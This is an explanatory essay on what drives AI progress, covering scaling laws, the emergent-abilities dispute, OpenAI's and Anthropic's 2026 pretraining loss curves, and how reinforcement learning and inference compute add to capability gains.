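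Chips, data and researchers all cost money, so one might argue that spending drives all the others. A comment on the forum post *Revisiting algorithmic progress* comes close to this view. The commenter argues that new methods come from trial and error, and that the trials use a great deal of compute that isn't counted in the final training run. On this account, "algorithmic" progress is really the result of more compute, and it would stall if compute stopped growing. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion. If a larger budget improves a developer's compute, data and methods all at once, a regression will tend to attribute the gains to whichever is measured best, which is compute. The high share for compute at the frontier may therefore partly reflect everything else that rich developers buy.

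Spending can't replace the other inputs in an account of progress, however, because the amount a dollar buys has changed so much. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, his own nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with a training run that cost $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough breakdown of sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. The individual numbers are guesses, but the total is not, and spending more on the run can't explain a fall in cost that large. Spending helps explain why compute, data and methods have all improved together, but not how much each would have achieved alone. For improvements that depend on scale, that question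 may have no single answer.

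## Whether lower loss predicts new abilities

A developer with a good scaling law can forecast a model's loss before training it. Customers, investors and governments mostly want to know what the model will be able to do, such as whether it will write working software, prove a theorem or break into a computer network. Predicting this from loss requires a rule that connects loss with ability, and nobody has found one that works in general.

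New abilities are hard to predict from loss partly because loss is an average over all tokens. A model has to multiply to predict what comes after "17 times 23 is", so learning to multiply lowers its loss, but text rarely calls for multiplication. Suppose it matters for one token in 10,000, and a model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 1 percent to 90 percent. Its surprisal on those tokens falls by ln 90, or 4.5 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045 nats. That change would be too small to notice on a loss curve, even though the model has gone from useless at multiplication to fairly good at it.

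### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some of the first evidence that abilities don't always improve as smoothly as loss came from arithmetic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) pointed out that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Loss fell smoothly across the same range of sizes.

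Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size. Google's PaLM did better, but only at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

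Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, suppose a task has ten independent steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability p^10. Suppose also that −ln p, the surprisal of a correct step, follows a power law in compute, halving with every tenfold increase.

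| Training compute | −ln p | Success on one step (p) | Success on all ten (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.347 | 71% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.173 | 84% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 92% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 96% | 65% |

Success on a single step improves steadily from the start, but success on the whole task stays close to zero and then rises sharply, even though nothing sudden has happened inside the model. On an exam of 100 such tasks, the smallest model would probably solve none, and an examiner would conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

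Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they used many more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above it. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92 percent of the reported cases of emergence involved one of two harsh scoring rules, either an exact match with the right answer or all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions. They also produced "emergence" in image-processing networks by deliberately choosing a harsh rule.

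This is good reason to think that many of the reported jumps are weak evidence of sudden changes in the models. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument when they found that small models' loss on the right answers was already improving while their scores were still near chance. But the argument does not make new abilities predictable, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program that needs ten parts to work fails if one is wrong, so its user cares about the last column of the table. A forecaster would therefore have to know p precisely in advance. If p might be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, success on ten steps might be anything from 20 to 60 percent. On a task of 100 steps, a model that is 98 percent reliable per step succeeds 13 percent of the time, while one that is 99.5 percent reliable succeeds 61 percent of the time. Real tasks are even harder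 to forecast, because a model that notices its own mistakes can do better than p^10.

Some jumps remain even under gentler scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data and plotted their test scores against loss instead of size. Models with equal loss had roughly equal scores, whatever their size. On several tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. On multiple-choice tests, the threshold remained when the team used continuous measures. Loss was a better guide to ability than size here, but the team found the threshold only after training the models. The 2.2 figure, like any loss figure, also can't be applied to another company's models.

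A comment on a forum page that shares its title with the Schaeffer paper, *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, may explain how models can gain abilities suddenly while loss falls smoothly. The commenter believes that the overall loss curve averages hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves and breakthroughs. If that is right, overall loss will stay predictable even when individual skills arrive abruptly. The commenter complains that forecasters confidently extend the overall curve but can't say at what loss a model would gain any skill that matters for safety.

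### Attempts to forecast test scores

OpenAI made the best-known attempt at an advance forecast before it finished training GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code from runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the prediction was accurate. It also tried to predict an ability, the share of programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. For this it fitted

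−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants. The logarithm is what makes this workable. In the ten-step example, ln(p^10) is just 10 × ln p, so if a single step follows a power law, the whole task follows one with the same exponent. The forecast for a group of 23 problems came out close to GPT-4's actual result.

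OpenAI could only use problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts. Repeated sampling can reveal an ability that an ordinary exam would miss, since a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. But there is no pass rate to extrapolate for problems that small models never solve, and those are the problems a forecaster of new abilities most wants to know about. Even within the chosen set, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The report also described a task on which earlier models had done worse as their size increased. The task was to judge whether a bet had been a sensible decision, whatever its outcome, and GPT-4 reversed the trend by getting nearly every case right.

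Few researchers can afford to train a series of models for each forecast, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 models that others had already released. A few underlying dimensions captured nearly all the differences among the models' scores on standard benchmarks. Within one family of models, these dimensions rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute, which explains why the same skill had appeared at different scales in GPT-3 and LaMDA. The paper then related the dimensions to harder tasks through an S-curve, like the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed that curve, and weaker models' results were enough to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many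 steps as an agent.

This is a success, though the method mainly forecasts one set of test scores from another. It works when the new ability is a harder version of something that existing benchmarks measure. It is less helpful for abilities that nobody has written a test for, and it needs some models whose scores have begun to rise from the bottom of the S-curve.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39 percent of them. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss sometimes reversed which of two training datasets appeared better for a task. The 39 percent figure depends on the tasks and the range of model sizes included, and small models score near chance on many tests.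 Still, a smooth published curve for one task is weak evidence that the next task will have one.

The choice of text matters because a model's loss can fall on Wikipedia without falling as much on a discussion forum or on computer code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, so researchers don't have to assume that a result on one kind holds for the others.

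More recent work on larger models gives a better result for averages. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

ECI score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date).

The loss of the base model (the model as it stands after pretraining) and the release date together explained 90 percent of the variance in the index scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. With only 19 models, the fit describes the recent past and doesn't test a forecast. It also covers only a single overall score, so it can't show when a model will first manage a particular task.

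### The curve OpenAI published in November 2026

Until recently, outsiders had almost no data on the loss of the most capable models, because developers kept it secret. On 22 November 2026, alongside Pachocki's essay, OpenAI released loss measurements for 13 of its base models, beginning with GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and held out from training.

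The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a much larger model. At these losses, the models typically give the correct next token a probability of 40.5 and 41.6 percent. The figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.9, because they were measured on code, which is more predictable than prose. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2's loss differed little from that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased internal model had a lower loss still.

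METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss falls by 0.12 in nine months on the new line, more than it did in the previous three and a half years.

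The multiple of seven is less certain than the change of direction. METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The old slope was nearly flat, so small changes to it greatly alter the ratio. If loss had been falling by 0.039 per year before 2026, the recent slope would be only four times as steep.

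The abilities that appeared along this curve are hard to match to the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A much bigger advance came on the steep part of the curve, when an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, infers from the achievements labeled on OpenAI's chart that the system was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. On METR's slope, the whole decline in loss from February to November raises the typical probability of the right token by about an eighth. Few forecasters would have predicted from that number that a model would solve a problem mathematicians had worked on for generations.

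### Doubts about the measurement

Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a file has a total surprisal of 900 nats and the old tokenizer cuts it into 1,000 tokens, for a loss of 0.90 per token. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 0.947 per token. That difference is as large as two years of progress on the old trend. Without a correction, the switch could have hidden real improvement during the flat stretch. It is a poor explanation for the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

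OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Random error from a small sample probably didn't create a sustained fall, because it would scatter the points above and below the trend. It also partly cancels when every model is tested on the same text. The bigger worry is that a small sample of one company's code may be unrepresentative.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about trends in AI, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. He objects partly that developers now put more emphasis on code in training, which would lower loss on code faster than loss on other text. This is plausible. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists choosing how much code to include among the unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining. Ivanov checked the objection on open models by measuring loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after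 the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly and had much the same relation to capability. Results on individual datasets agreed less well, however, and OpenAI tested on only one. Ivanov's check makes it unlikely that the fall is only an effect of testing on code, but it doesn't establish that loss on ordinary prose also fell seven times faster.

### Why loss began to fall faster

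OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, and the lack of such a plot matters because a curve over time mixes growth in compute with better methods and data. The steep fall could therefore come from a sudden increase in compute under an unchanged scaling law, from a better recipe at constant compute, or from both.

gw argues that ordinary causes are enough. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, on this account, while its researchers went on finding improvements that they couldn't yet use in a large run. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to the break in METR's fit. Five or six months then passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which would leave time for one or more larger training runs of three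 to four months each. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that it is the explanation others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the recent slope is partly a catch-up and shouldn't be extrapolated far. METR's two slopes together give an average decline of roughly 0.045 a year since 2022, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. It is also possible that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up, in which case the decline might continue or steepen. Both explanations could be true, and a single break in a series of 13 points isn't enough to tell them apart.

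Data from a second company, Anthropic, help a little. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out what RL adds. As oaoage explains, each company measures loss with its own code, so we can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model shows a sharp drop in loss and scores well above Anthropic's best public model.

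Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. This fits gw's account fairly well, because the trend would change more sharply at a company that had stalled and then resumed progress than at one that had never stalled. Some acceleration at Anthropic still needs explaining, though.

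Very large training runs may not be the reason. 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another author of the 2020 paper, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less. That threshold is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, a 2022 model. If Anthropic's loss fell faster while its training runs stayed below that size, better data and methods probably explain much of the improvement.

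### Capability sped up at a different time

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results it had not been fitted to. Progress sped up on three of the measures when reasoning models appeared in 2024: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the length of tasks that models can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. OpenAI's loss was almost flat throughout this period, though it should have improved faster too if loss tracked ability closely.

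The acceleration in 2024 came largely from OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores separately and found that OpenAI's began rising about twice as fast that year, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's change to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it came from moving to large-scale RL, as OpenAI had done a year earlier. Either way, OpenAI's capability trend steepened midway through the flat stretch of its loss curve.

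In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss fell much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible reason on 5 December, in a note that Techkoll summarises. They think models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how well the finished model uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before it answers. Using tokens better can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between these two abilities, and both indexes let models use tokens freely.

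One of Epoch AI's results supports this idea. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration in 2024. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which leaves little room for extra work, so one would expect better use of tokens to matter least there. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so it might have missed a break in the trend. The explanation in the METR note also doesn't fully account for 2026. If the indexes kept to their old trend while loss fell several times faster, then either gains from the use of tokens slowed at about the same time or the indexes respond only weakly to loss. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

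### Pachocki's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Pachocki believes that to understand how AI is advancing, one should follow progress in training better predictors. A good reason to do so is that text records people reasoning, calculating and explaining, so a model that predicts it better must in some way capture more of what produced it. Lorica notes that loss has also held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and Raschka is struck by how closely it still tracks the performance users notice.

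Mowshowitz quotes a reply to the graph from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. "Not one soul", Yudkowsky wrote, had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the graph's vertical axis. Taken literally, this is a little too strong. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's programming results before training ended, and Ruan and colleagues showed that weaker models provide useful information about stronger ones. But these forecasts concerned tests on which existing models already had some success. Yudkowsky is right about abilities as consequential as solving open problems in mathematics, because nobody had predicted the level of loss at which a model would gain them.

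The evidence supports a narrower claim than Pachocki's title suggests. Among models with similar later training, lower loss usually goes with greater general ability, and a large fall in loss is a good reason to expect some kind of improvement. But low loss is not strictly required for ability. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur in the text, yet it could be as capable as any other model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, use the same case to show how a developer might evade a limit based on loss.

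Pachocki also thinks that a burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms used to train AI models, similar to recent ones in other fields, could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Others will be able to check this forecast, which, as Lorica reports it, includes a date but no level of loss.

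## Whether reinforcement learning and longer thinking add new drivers

Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning (RL) or of longer thinking by the finished model, and developers have spent heavily on both since 2024. Both use compute, which was already on the list of drivers, so they may not add a new one. That depends on whether compute has much the same effect wherever developers spend it.

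If total compute is still the main driver of progress, the combined compute used for a model's pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference should predict its ability about as well as pretraining compute used to. If RL and inference are separate drivers, models with the same pretraining should differ widely in ability, each kind of compute should have its own scaling curve, and the pace of progress should have changed when developers began using RL and longer thinking. Unlike pretraining, RL also needs a supply of tasks that a program can grade, and a shortage of them could hold a company back however many chips it owned.

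### Models with equal loss

The clearest evidence for a separate driver is in the post Kaplan published in December 2026, which compares pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网 reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
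| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can be compared only within a company. The index scores agree well with the public index, where Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

The first three rows suggest that OpenAI built its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, on much the same base as GPT-4o. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 by the older route of scaling up pretraining, using about ten times the pretraining compute of earlier models, as Toby Ord estimates in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). Its loss was clearly lower, and it scored 10 points more than GPT-4o but 12 fewer than o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set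 a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

OpenAI has not published how much compute o1's RL took. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model of the same generation, took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. If o1 was similar, a few percent of extra training compute, plus longer answers, improved its abilities more than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute did.

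These comparisons can't separate RL from longer thinking, because o1 and o3 have both. They also don't show that pretraining is unimportant. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the "harness" (the software that supplies a model with tools and runs it as an agent) lets it apply the knowledge to a job. On this view, RL relies on knowledge from pretraining and should eventually need a better base model. Recent Claude models fit this view, since their loss and index score improved together. Between Fable 5 in June 2026 and an unreleased model in November, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index score rose from 169.9 to 186.3.

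### What open models gain at a fixed loss

A few models from two companies might be exceptional, but Ivanov's regression estimates an average across 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, index scores rose 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52 percent (95 percent interval 35 to 75) of the pace that Ivanov measured for the best open reasoning models by Epoch AI's method. So if their base models had stopped improving, open models would still have advanced about half as fast as the open frontier did.

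The result is fairly robust within its small sample. Ivanov corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers, and the kind of text used to measure loss barely affected the share. Restricting the data to one developer's models changed the share more, but still within the margins of error. One large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is missing because it did not fit on Ivanov's machine.

The 52 percent is harder to break down, because the regression has a term for release date but none for RL or inference compute. The date therefore stands in for everything that improved after pretraining, including better RL methods, more graded tasks, longer answers and, quite possibly, training on the outputs of stronger closed models. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the estimate covers only the steady improvement after the switch to reasoning. It excludes the jump that came with the switch, which was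 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1. Ivanov says it is far from certain that the figure applies to closed models.

### How performance rises with RL compute

For RL to count as a driver in the sense that pretraining compute does, more of it should bring a predictable gain. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for the curve. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that have checkable answers. Every 100 training steps they gave it 1,000 held-out problems, 16 attempts at each, and recorded the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeeded. They fitted

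R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute spent on RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. The pass rate plotted against the logarithm of compute forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens.

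A hypothetical model illustrates the effects of the ceiling and the slope. It starts at 20 percent and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | A = 0.6, B = 1 | A = 0.6, B = 2 | A = 0.7, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 60% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 60% | 70% |

Raising B gets the model to the same ceiling sooner, while raising A lifts the ceiling itself, though the gain is hard to notice at 1,000 GPU-hours. A developer who picks a training recipe from short trials can therefore pick the wrong one, and Khatri and colleagues found methods that looked better on small budgets and worse on large ones. Most of the popular refinements they tried changed B and left A roughly the same. The exceptions included a different training objective and a numerical fix. Computing the network's last layer at higher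 precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so the ceiling depends on mundane engineering details as well as on the model.

Far above its midpoint, the curve resembles the pretraining laws: the distance left to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), a power law, just as the reducible part of the loss shrinks as a power of compute. With B at 1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about nine tenths of the remaining distance, whereas under the 2022 law it removes less than a third of the reducible loss. An RL run with such a curve is therefore nearly finished a couple of tenfold increases past its midpoint, while pretraining gives small returns over many. Below the midpoint the resemblance disappears, because each tenfold increase brings a larger gain than the last. Khatri and colleagues also tried fitting a power law to the whole run and found the S-curve fit much more stable,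 which makes sense for a score that can't pass 100 percent.

When extrapolated, the formula fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched the run's results up to 100,000. On Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000. These forecasts were good, but they extended compute only by factors of two and about three, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

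The formula also holds only for one model and one set of problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that Scout matched and then passed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. The pretrained model thus affects the RL curve, as Raschka's division of labour would suggest.

Work from 2026 casts some doubt on whether the plateau matters in practice. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it usually appears only in a late stage that most RL runs never reach. Several teams have therefore used a simpler, log-linear law,

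R = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref),

where b and C_ref are fitted constants and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The middle of an S-curve is close to a straight line of this kind. In the first column of the table, the two steps from 1,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours add 16 points each. Both laws fitted the data almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variation that a formula accounts for) above 0.99 on average, so the quality of the fit can't tell a developer whether a ceiling is near. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics and less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

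Developers now aim for the straight line. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL system for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to sustain log-linear gains over many thousands of steps. A straight line on this chart still means that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last, and the line must flatten before the score reaches 100 percent. Harder problems can make further gains possible, but someone has to supply them.

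Models also learn less from each unit of compute in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, the model could write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of solution before it received one grade, and a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that the change from pretraining to RL cut the information a model could gain per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. This estimate treats all bits as equally useful, but whether a proof is correct is probably far more useful to a developer than which of two synonyms an author chose. Still, the estimate helps explain why training on long tasks takes so much compute.

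### What inference compute buys

A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 7 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens and 200 times as much, 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, for one of 100,000 tokens, leaving aside the extra compute needed to handle long texts. Training Chinchilla, which was that size, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as about 42 million of the long answers. Letting an existing model think for longer therefore takes much less compute than training a better one if a hard problem only needs to be solved once, but training is the better use of compute for a skill that users call on billions of times.

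The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to ask the model repeatedly and take a majority vote. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 68 percent of the time and the majority of 25 is right 85 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 32 percent with five answers. Reasoning models use the extra compute more effectively because RL teaches them to write a long chain of thought, in which they can try an approach, check it and start again. The extra tokens can therefore contain work that a single short answer would leave out.

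How much longer thinking can add depends on a distinction Tillman (2026) drew in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. For some models, thinking longer helps only up to about the maximum length they used on a task during RL, say 100,000 tokens. Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were like this. Other models trained only up to that length keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and thinks that companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

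Tillman sets the boundary, N, at the per-task compute below which 99 percent of the training compute was spent, so that a single very long task in training doesn't change the result. Two measures describe performance beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier curve predicted. If a model scores 60 percent at N, the earlier curve predicts 70 percent at ten times N, and the model actually reaches 65 percent, the slope is 0.5. Tillman expects higher ceilings in mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise partial progress, than in work where it can't.

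Inference compute counts as a separate driver only if models keep improving when they use more compute per task than they did in training. If they don't, inference compute is hardly independent of RL, because a user can only pay to bring out what RL taught, and the useful maximum rises only when the developer trains on longer tasks. With compute extrapolation, a user can pay for performance that the developer never saw in training, so inference spending becomes a driver in its own right. Outsiders can seldom tell which case applies, since companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task during training.

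### Whether the gains can last

Ord argues that progress from RL and inference is real but expensive, and that much of it can't be repeated. All forms of compute scaling, including pretraining, need exponentially growing inputs to deliver steady gains, and no input can grow exponentially forever. By Ord's analysis, most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using much more compute each time the model runs. AI agents can do increasingly long tasks, but the dollar cost of those tasks may be rising even faster than their length.

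Part of the argument is that RL compute could grow this quickly only once, because companies started from so little. Khatri and colleagues put the increase from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. In February 2026 Ord saw room for about another tenfold increase before RL matched pretraining in size, and a further tenfold after that if companies were willing to spend on the scale of GPT-4.5. After that, RL could grow only as fast as the whole budget. Ord expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, with scaling perhaps half as important to progress as it had been since 2020. He doesn't rule out that new forms of scaling will always arrive in time to replace the exhausted ones, as happened for decades with computer chips.

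Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of the costs. It includes a simple check of whether inference costs double faster than the time horizon METR measures with its tasks. Suppose the horizon goes from one hour of human work to two, and the cost of a task of that length goes from $10 to $20. The model still costs $10 for each hour of work it replaces, so anyone who could afford it before can afford it now. If the cost goes to $40 instead, the price per hour has doubled to $20. Two more such doublings would bring the hourly price to $80, and a person may well be cheaper than that.

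On affordability, Redwood's objection is serious, because Ord has little data and reports only "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in METR's limited cost figures. But the check can't show what caused the progress. Longer tasks take more tokens even for a model that is no better per token, and falling prices can hide a rise in the number of operations. It is quite possible that longer thinking produced much of the gain and that customers can go on paying for it. Inference would then be a lasting driver, and one of Ord's reasons for forecasting a slowdown would no longer hold.

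Ord suspected that once the easy gains from RL ran down, companies would return to pretraining for what they could still get from it, and progress would come from a mixture of sources. That expectation has fared well. METR's analysis by Cotra and Denain dates the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss to the same month, February 2026. The size of that fall is harder to reconcile with Ord's view that gains from pretraining were running out, unless Ord is also right that the graph is misleading.

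### When the pace changed

An important new driver should change the overall trend. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 8-point difference is close to the 6.9 that Ivanov found at a fixed loss. This is roughly what we would expect if later training added its own gains to the old trend, but the two figures describe different models and may agree by chance.

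Almost any series can seem to have a break when lines are fitted after the fact, so Epoch AI's tests of how well curves predict later results are better evidence. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It scored each one mainly on how well it predicted the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

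On the three measures that sped up, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. If the acceleration was smooth, reasoning models would not be needed to explain it.

On WeirdML, the set of machine-learning tasks that showed no change, a single straight line predicted the results best. WeirdML leaves little room for extra inference compute, and Epoch AI adds that developers have not directed their RL at tasks of this kind. Both facts would explain the missing acceleration if RL and inference compute caused the acceleration elsewhere, but so would the short record before reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and RL works best, so they are less independent of one another than they look,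 and the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to grade.

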